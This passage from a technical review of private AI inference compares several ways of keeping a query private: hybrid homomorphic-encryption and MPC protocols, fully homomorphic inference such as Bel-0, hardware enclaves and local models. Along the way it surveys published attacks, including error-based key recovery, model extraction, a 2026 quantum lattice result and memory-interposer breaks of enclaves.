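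Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a definition in between. The attacker submits pairs of messages, and a hidden bit determines whether the challenger encrypts the first or the second message of each pair. The attacker can have functions computed on the ciphertexts, but sees a decrypted result only if the first messages and the second messages should give the same result. The decrypted results should therefore not reveal the hidden bit. CKKS does not meet this definition, but cryptographers generally presumed that exact schemes such as BFV, BGV and TFHE would, because rounding removes the error before anyone sees the result.

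In February 2024, a team from the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) and another from the company CryptoLab showed that common implementations of the exact schemes fail too. If the error grows large enough during a computation, the rounded result is wrong. An attacker who can see when this happens learns something about the error and, after enough observations, the key. Pelissier reports that the CEA team recovered BFV keys from three libraries on a standard machine, taking from a few minutes to a couple of hours. An attack on one TFHE implementation took less than a second.

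How long the attack takes depends heavily on the parameters. For TFHE-rs, a library from Zama, the attack needed about 20,000 wrong results. Collecting them on a laptop took under four hours with a nondefault setting and would have taken more than 300 years with the default. The CEA team's attack failed against the library HElib because HElib does not decrypt a ciphertext whose error has grown too large.

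For CKKS, the usual remedy is to add fresh random noise to a result before sharing it, which hides the original error but makes the answer less accurate. Developers disagree about how much noise is enough. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues (2024) recovered keys from an implementation in the OpenFHE library that based the noise on typical errors rather than worst-case ones. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues replied that the attack misused the library by estimating the noise for one computation and then running another. They proposed defining security for a stated application, since noise that covers every possible computation often requires impractically large parameters. Their reply is reasonable if both sides run the stated computation, but a cheating server might run a different one.

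Two-party hybrid protocols are well suited to keeping decrypted results private. In the protocol of Zhu and colleagues, the device does all the decrypting and keeps the final result. An app that sent raw scores back to the company, perhaps in an error report, would break the condition that decrypted results stay on the device. Sharing only the chosen word or category is much less risky, because it hides the small error in the scores unless that error changed the choice.

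The danger is greater in threshold decryption, where several parties share a key and all see what they decrypt together, because any of them could be the attacker. Pelissier notes that both teams discussed such attacks, and that these systems need countermeasures even if an attack would take a very large number of decryptions.

### What the answer gives away

Even if every party follows the protocol and every ciphertext is safe, the user still receives an answer, and the definition of security permits the user to learn anything that the answer implies. In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues mention membership inference, an attack that uses only access to a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on, so an unusually confident diagnosis might suggest that a certain patient's scan came from the hospital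 that built the model.

A model's answers can also reveal its training data and some of its weights. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 passages that ChatGPT had memorized verbatim, using about $200 of queries. A year later, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the complete final weight matrix of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. A language model uses this matrix to turn a short list of numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so the scores follow a pattern that depends on the matrix. With enough scores, an attacker can work out the length of the list and then the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

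Neither attack involved breaking encryption, and running the same models under a hybrid protocol wouldn't have stopped them. The protocol could make such attacks harder to detect, because the service could count queries but couldn't read them to look for suspicious ones, as an ordinary service can.

Model owners can still limit what they return. After the 2024 attack, OpenAI and Google restricted what their services revealed about scores. A hybrid protocol can do the same by finding the highest score under MPC and giving the user only the winning category, though this requires more comparisons. It reduces the leak but doesn't end it, because some membership attacks need only the category. Training the model with differential privacy goes further by limiting the influence of any one record, but it tends to lower accuracy.

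### Hard problems on lattices

All the HE schemes discussed so far rest on the assumption that one mathematical problem is hard. In a CKKS ciphertext, b hides the message behind a·s and a small error. Without the message, what remains is called learning with errors (LWE). An attacker gets a table of random numbers A and the results

y = A·s + e (mod q)

and has to find s. Smart, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, calls this "a noisy version of linear algebra". The best known attacks treat it as a search for unusually short or close points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

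Plain LWE needs large tables, so practical schemes use structured ones. Ring-LWE replaces the random table with one built entirely from the coefficients of polynomials. Module-LWE uses a small grid of such polynomials. The number of coefficients in each polynomial is the degree n, and the size of the grid is the rank k. CKKS uses polynomials whose degree is a power of two, as do ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST post-quantum standards for agreeing on keys and signing messages, respectively. The structure makes all three schemes faster but also gives an attacker something extra to exploit.

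On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results that an unreleased Claude model had found. The most important describes a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers, who formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

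n^(poly(k)·log n)

where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this grows much more slowly than an exponential function such as 2ⁿ. As a simple illustration, n^(log₂ n) and 2ⁿ are both 65,536 when n is 16. When n is 64, the first is about 69 billion and the second about 18 billion billion. Functions of the slower kind are called quasi-polynomial.

This result describes how the computation needed for the attack grows, and that computation is enormous even for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG estimates that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against them. Older attacks on these versions need vastly less computation but are still out of reach. Anthropic found no better conventional-computer attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the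 theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

Reactions differed more in emphasis than in substance. The mathematician Steven Galbraith called the result "over-hyped" (Ilanko, 2026, *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity*). Shortly before the papers appeared, Aaronson wrote that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although current encryption was in no imminent danger (Aaronson, 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*). After reading the main paper, Aaronson added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make the practical schemes any easier to break.

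### What the new attack means for HE

The reassurance about ML-KEM and ML-DSA doesn't automatically apply to HE. Those standards reach higher security levels by raising the rank while keeping the degree at 256, and CIRG notes that the new attack's advantage comes from raising the degree. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also bases part of the reassurance on degree size, because the standardized schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024 and the attack has an advantage only at "extremely large" degrees.

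Each additional level of multiplication in HE needs a larger modulus, which makes LWE easier to solve if everything else is fixed. Designers compensate by raising the polynomial degree. Smart gives typical degrees of 2¹⁵ or 2¹⁶ for BGV, a close relative of CKKS. These are at least 128 times the degree used in ML-KEM. TFHE uses degrees below 2¹¹.

The new attack gains on the old ones as size increases, and HE uses larger sizes than the standards. This doesn't show that the attack beats the old ones at HE's sizes, let alone that it is practical. The cost also depends, as Ryan notes, on the modulus, the error size and the rank, and HE's values for these differ from the standards' too. CIRG estimates costs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA but not for HE. It asks more generally whether improved attacks will reach "other practical structured-lattice systems", a category that includes HE.

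Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded the HE company Duality Technologies, responded to the news with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), whose summary says that "stress-testing cryptography strengthens it". That is true of the field over decades, but it doesn't help a user decide whether a ciphertext sent today will still be secret in 2050.

Another line of attack, which doesn't need a quantum computer, uses the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. OpenAI's AI achieved that refutation in October 2026. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, had ChatGPT write out how a theorem from that work leads to an attack on structured LWE that runs in slightly less than exponential time. The basic version applies to keys made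 only of zeros and ones and to errors within a narrow known range, with extensions to other cases. The document disclaims any practical attack, and it gives no crossover with existing attacks because the method would begin to help only at astronomically large sizes.

### The false alarm of 2024

A withdrawn result from 2024 shows how differently one lattice attack can affect HE and the standards. On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen published an apparent polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters. Five days later, Smart worked through the conditions for four schemes. The theorem required a modulus q of at least roughly β⁴·m², where m is the number of equations the attacker has and β measures the size of the errors. The table gives q as a power of n, here the number of unknowns in the key. Kyber and Dilithium became ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

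| Scheme | Purpose | Modulus the scheme uses | Modulus the attack required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber | Agreeing on keys | about n | n^2.8 |
| Dilithium | Signatures | n^2.2 | n^3.2 |
| BGV | HE | n^68 | n^2.6 |
| TFHE | HE | n^5.8 | n^13.6 |

On this first reading, BGV met the condition by a very large margin, and the other three schemes did not meet it. The very large modulus that gives BGV room for many multiplications appeared to expose it. A reply in *The Paper*, on the OpenFHE library's forum, grouped BFV and CKKS with BGV because they have a similar relation between n and q.

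Two days later, Smart had reversed the conclusion about BGV. With errors as small as BGV's, the algorithm required more than 500 million equations, while a real key normally supplies only as many equations as it has unknowns. An attacker can combine existing equations to make new ones, but this makes the errors grow. TFHE was safe because its errors are so large that the attack would have needed about 2⁶⁴ repetitions. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the algorithm's ninth step. Chen announced the bug that day and could not repair it.

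Cryptographers drew different lessons from the episode. In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Schneier reports that Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, called it psychologically significant because it showed how much remained to be discovered about quantum attacks on lattices. Craig Gentry, who invented the first FHE scheme, thought the attack changed nothing because it didn't work. Schneier agreed with Shamir, and the results of November 2026 suggest that Shamir's was the better judgment.

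Another false alarm came in August 2026, when Daniel Simon announced a possible link in a chain of attacks on lattice problems. fprox, in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, listed FHE among the technologies at risk, then added "No!" to the title. Anthropic's result has held up better than either claim and came with software for checking it, but the 2024 precedent is a reason to wait for a scheme-by-scheme analysis before drawing conclusions about CKKS.

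### If the assumption failed

Aaronson wrote in *That IACR preprint* (2024) that a full quantum break of LWE would "lay waste" to FHE in a world with large quantum computers. The server in a hybrid protocol receives the public key, the evaluation keys and every ciphertext. If it keeps them and such a break later makes it possible to compute the secret key, it can decrypt the user's old queries.

CIRG encourages combining encryption schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. A web browser can do this by mixing two independently agreed secrets into one key. HE can't simply wrap its ciphertexts in a second kind of encryption, because the server has to compute on them. Designers could build HE on unstructured LWE, where Anthropic found no improved attack, but they would lose the polynomial structure that lets a single ciphertext hold thousands of numbers.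 Much of the speed of current protocols depends on that structure.

In the MPC half of a hybrid protocol, freshly masked shares stay secret however powerful the attacker's computer is, but oblivious transfer needs public-key cryptography to get started. Many implementations use elliptic curves for this step, and a large quantum computer could break them with far less effort than the new lattice attack needs. Developers can replace this step with a post-quantum version more easily than they can replace HE.

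*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports that, as of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking any encryption in practical use. A user whose query will be harmless in ten years has little reason to worry about these lattice results, but someone encrypting a genome or a psychiatric history is relying on nobody improving the attacks enough to break the encryption within a lifetime.

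## When do other ways of keeping a query private do better?

A hybrid protocol has three main alternatives. The server can do the whole computation under FHE or work on readable data inside protected hardware, or the user can run a smaller model locally and never send the query. All three avoid the thousands of round trips that slow hybrids down over long distances, and at least one of them is now the better choice for most users.

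### FHE without MPC

On 30 November 2026, the startup Belfort released Bel-0, a public preview that runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B entirely on encrypted data. The model has 8 billion weights, about 70 times as many as BERT-base. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) reports a speed of about two tokens a second on eight Nvidia B200 data-center GPUs. *Current limitations*, a chapter of Belfort's white paper, reports 1.7.

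*Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) describes a system that uses CKKS. The user's device encrypts the prompt, and the server runs all 32 layers on the ciphertexts, bootstrapping in each layer. Like the hybrid protocol CryptoGen, Bel-0 stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in encrypted form. It also chooses each token under encryption, so the server can start on the next token without waiting for the device to decrypt the previous one. The first token arrives after 4.8 seconds, and a 100-token answer takes about a minute. The same model runs roughly 70 times as fast without encryption.

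Bel-0 uses Llama's original weights. Over 1,000 prompts and 304,061 tokens, its output differed from the unencrypted model's at 0.028% of tokens, or about 85 times. If such differences are spread evenly, about one in every 36 answers of 100 tokens contains one. That is a small loss, though a single changed word can change the rest of a reply.

The preview accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513. It doesn't allow follow-up questions and serves one request at a time. All users share one secret key, and the white paper discloses the seed that generates it, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it. Belfort therefore tells people to enter only test data. Testers have already run the system with their own keys, but each secret key needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys, which would take an hour to upload at 100 megabits per second.

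After that upload, each request adds only about half a megabyte, or 1.4 megabytes if the server streams a 100-token answer. EncFormer, the hybrid protocol of Zhu and colleagues, sends more than 2 gigabytes to process one short text with BERT-base. About 20 such texts would use as much data as Bel-0's keys.

### How much of the case for adding MPC survives?

The case for hybrids was that FHE is slow and inaccurate at nonlinear steps. Bel-0 weakens that case on both speed and accuracy. CryptoGen, a hybrid, needed 3.3 minutes per token for GPT-2, while Bel-0 needs 0.6 seconds for Llama, a far larger model. But CryptoGen ran on a 16-core processor and Bel-0 on eight of Nvidia's most expensive GPUs, so hardware could account for most of that gap.

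Comparing round trips is fairer, because they don't depend on the GPU. EncFormer needs roughly 2,200 round trips for GPT-2. With Llama's 32 blocks it would need about 5,900, if a single new token needs as many as a whole text. These would take 1.8 seconds between two machines in one building with a round-trip time of 0.3 milliseconds, three times as long as Bel-0 takes to produce a token. With a round-trip time of 80 milliseconds, they would take almost eight minutes.

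FHE has also caught up on BERT-base. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) report in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, a tutorial for the database conference VLDB, that their FHE-only system Tricycle runs the model on a GPU in 100.55 seconds without retraining it. EncFormer, which does need retraining, took about 126 seconds on its fastest network and almost nine minutes on its slowest. Because the two systems ran in different setups, the 25-second gap on the fast network means little, but the gap on the slow one is too large to dismiss.

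Lim and colleagues are more pessimistic in the tutorial itself. They write that existing FHE systems "remain far from practical deployment" and call fully encrypted text generation an open challenge. They thought it needed a single system with an encrypted store of attention keys and values, a way to choose tokens under encryption, and an encrypted version of the table that turns each chosen token back into numbers. If Bel-0 works as Faisal describes, it has all three. Belfort's claim to have the first language model that runs entirely on encrypted data is more doubtful, because Al Badawi and colleagues had already counted 20 CKKS systems that run language models end to end. Bel-0's advances are that it runs about 20 times as fast as the best academic prototype and that anyone can try it.

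The tutorial's judgment on practicality still mostly holds. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar. The longest answer the preview allows after a full prompt is 385 tokens, which would cost about 14 cents at that price and take nearly four minutes. This is poor for conversation but tolerable for classifying contracts overnight, the kind of job Belfort recommends. The company plans a model with 27 billion weights for 2027 and one with 70 billion later.

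### Smaller models

Many useful models are much smaller than Llama. Google's open-source compiler HEIR converts trained models into programs that run on encrypted inputs, a job that would otherwise take a team of cryptographers. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) presents four examples, and a companion post, *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026), gives their running times on a single processor thread.

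| Model | Time under encryption |
|---|---|
| Credit card fraud detector, three layers | 2 seconds |
| Detector of unusual network traffic | 30 seconds |
| Content recommender | 5 minutes |
| Detector of spoken trigger words, ten layers | 20 minutes |

The fraud detector takes half a millisecond without encryption, so HE makes it about 4,000 times slower. Yet it is an easy case, because its input fits into one ciphertext and it never needs bootstrapping. GPUs speed up harder cases a great deal. Kun's colleagues got the recommender down to about half a second on one GPU, compared with 10 milliseconds unencrypted on a CPU.

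In September 2026, Kun thought models with billions of weights were still out of practical reach, and knew of no encrypted language model that could continue without a trip back to the client after each token. Bel-0 made the second point out of date within three months. Kun's concern about keys has held up better. The largest HEIR examples need about 40 gibibytes of evaluation keys per user. For a service with a million users, Kun estimates 512 hard drives of 20 terabytes, at a cost of $250,000. The keys would actually fill more than 2,100 drives, about four times as many, and cost about $1.1 million to store, which is still only about a dollar per user. Moving a user's keys from disk to the GPU for each request is a bigger problem. Kun expects this to take hundreds of milliseconds, about as long as the encrypted computation itself, and nobody else can use the GPU while one user's keys fill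 its memory.

### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer designed to hide its contents from the computer's operator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the chip and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading that memory. Inside the enclave, the model works on unencrypted numbers, so it needs no polynomials, bootstrapping or secret shares.

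Attestation lets the user check that there is an enclave at the other end of the connection. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The user's device checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software, and sends the query only if they match. The device and the enclave agree on a secret key, so the operator handles only encrypted messages.

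This protection barely slows responses. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that ran an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, which extends the protection from the processor to the GPU. With Qwen-32B, a model four times the size of Llama 3.1 8B, and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the protection added just under 1% to the response time.

Some companies already sell confidential computing. In September 2026, Cohere added it at no extra charge to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate copy of its models. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the service combines a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says every query returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the system checks the machine for each query or only at startup,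 which matters if someone tampers with the machine while it is running. Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves the models, so outside auditors can look for code that logs or leaks data. Until then, customers can confirm which software is running but must rely on Cohere's account of what it does.

Consumer products use a similar idea without users having to think about it. Google's *Private AI Compute* introduces a service that runs Gemini models in the cloud for tasks too demanding for a phone, and promises that not even Google can see the data. Similarly, with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone handles small tasks itself and sends larger ones to servers. Apple says it neither stores nor views the data there, according to Semafor's *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy wary users*.

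Attestation can also show that the server ran the promised model, which Bel-0's users cannot check. Belfort responds that conventional cloud services offer no proof either. That is a fair point about ordinary chatbots, but a working enclave does offer proof.

### What someone with access to the server can do

In 2025, several research teams broke these protections with an interposer, a cheap circuit board that sits between a memory chip and its slot and records the data passing through. That data is encrypted, but the same value can produce the same ciphertext again. If a memory cell can hold only 0 or 1, for example, the board may record only two different ciphertexts there. Once the attacker works out which ciphertext stands for which value, every later reading reveals the value. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext for data with few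 possible values.

A team at KU Leuven built one such device, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD had fixed an earlier attack by the same team with software updates, but Battering RAM exploits the hardware's design. It and a similar attack called WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extended the approach to the newer DDR5 with *TEE.fail*. Their device costs under $1,000, as SecurityWeek reports, and it also defeats attestation for Nvidia's confidential GPUs, because that attestation depends on the processor's enclave. An attacker who can forge attestation could run a model with no protection while the user's device receives a valid report.

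Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes and requires both physical access and control of the core of the operating system. A remote hacker can't meet these conditions, but the cloud company can meet them much more easily because it owns the building and runs the operating system. The enclave's protection is therefore weakest against the company that promises "not even we can see your data", and against a government that can order that company to cooperate.

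Still, someone has to install the device before or during the query. FHE can be attacked afterward, because the server can keep the ciphertexts until someone breaks the encryption. If an enclave was intact when it handled a query and then erased it, the operator has no data from the computation to decrypt later, although a recording of the connection could still be decrypted if its encryption were broken.

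The published attacks target Intel, AMD and Nvidia products, so they aren't direct evidence against services that use other chips. They do show that such an attack costs little for someone with physical access to the machine.

### HE inside an enclave

Natarajan and Dai's *CHEX-MIX* combines HE with a hardware enclave so that the query stays private even if the hardware fails. In their setting, a company wants to run its model on a rented cloud server. Under HE alone, the server can't read the user's data but needs the weights in readable form, so the company has to trust the cloud provider with its model. In CHEX-MIX, the client encrypts the data with HE and the server computes on the ciphertexts inside an enclave. HE hides the data from everyone but the client, while the enclave hides the weights from the cloud provider and prevents it from altering the computation.

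If someone breaks CHEX-MIX's enclave with an interposer, they get the model but not the query. This protects the user better than Talaria, whose enclave holds unmasked activations that the same break would expose. CHEX-MIX also assumes that both the client and the cloud may cheat, whereas most hybrids assume that everyone follows the protocol. Natarajan and Dai ran it on one of Microsoft's confidential cloud machines and report high efficiency and little network traffic. But it can't be faster than the HE it uses, so for a large language model the user would wait at least as long as with FHE alone.

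### Never sending the query

A user who runs the model locally doesn't have to trust a server, a chip's attestation key or the hardness of a lattice problem. Running locally also hides the fact that the user made a query at all, which none of the other approaches can do. Belfort acknowledges that its server sees the time, size and network address of every request. Keeping data on users' devices appeals to companies too. Kun gives the example of Google Maps, which moved users' location histories onto their phones in late 2024, partly because police kept obtaining warrants for the data.

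The user gives up the abilities of larger models. Belfort describes Llama 3.1 8B as good at focused tasks but far behind the best current models in reasoning and knowledge. This weakens the case for encrypted inference, because Llama's weights are public and a model of this size fits on one good consumer graphics card. Cunningham's RTX 3090 ran the similar Mistral 7B at about 39 tokens a second, more than 20 times as fast as Bel-0 on eight B200s. Anyone who owns such a card has no practical reason to use Bel-0. Phone users have more reason to, although a compressed model on the phone may be enough to summarize a message or draft a reply.

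Encryption is more attractive when the owner won't release the weights or the model is too large for the user's hardware. Bel-0 is not yet too large for a well-equipped user to run. Belfort aims to make encrypted inference cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029, which would make encryption more attractive even to such users, but this depends on chips the company hasn't built yet.

### Which option suits which user?

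| Approach | What privacy depends on | Speed in a published test | What others can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | The user's own device and software | 39 tokens a second, Mistral 7B on an RTX 3090 | Nothing from the query itself |
| Enclave | The chip's design, and nobody tampering with the server | Within 1% of normal, Qwen-32B with long inputs | Time and size of messages; possibly the text, if someone attacks the hardware |
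| FHE alone | A hard lattice problem and the user's software | 1.7 tokens a second, Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s | Time, size and origin of requests |
| Hybrid protocol | A hard lattice problem, and both sides following the protocol | 2 to 9 minutes for one text, BERT-base on an A100 | Time, size and origin of requests, and the number of exchanges |

For everyday questions to a capable chatbot, an enclave is the only one of the three server-based options that runs at a comfortable speed. It is a sensible protection against hackers, prying employees without access to the machines, and a company that might otherwise train on its customers' data. A dissident whose government can enter the data center needs stronger protection, which for now mostly means a local model. FHE suits short, occasional jobs over an ordinary internet connection, such as running a small medical classifier whose owner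 won't release it.

Deployment has followed the same pattern. Lim and colleagues name three companies that use enclaves (Duality Technologies, NEAR.AI and Tinfoil) and two with an interest in FHE (Cornami and Zama). Duality uses enclaves even though Goldwasser co-founded it as an HE company. For protocols that combine MPC with HE, they cite only research papers. Some company may run such a hybrid privately, but every commercial service described here relies on an enclave.

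Hybrids may still be useful between organizations. Kun thinks the best early uses of HE are jobs where both the data and the model are sensitive, there are few users, and results aren't needed quickly. One example is a factory that wants a machine's manufacturer to diagnose a fault without learning how much the factory produces. These conditions also suit a hybrid, provided both sides have proper servers and a fast link between them. A hybrid also needs far fewer evaluation keys, because most of them are for bootstrapping.

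MPC also has an advantage when the server needs the result, as in Kun's example of a fingerprint check. Under FHE, only the user can decrypt the outcome, so the server would have to trust the user's report of it or demand a complicated proof. In MPC, the two sides can agree in advance that the server learns only whether the fingerprint matched. A dishonest user could still alter a share to turn a failed check into a successful one, so a real login system would need the secret tags that protocols like Muse use against cheating clients.
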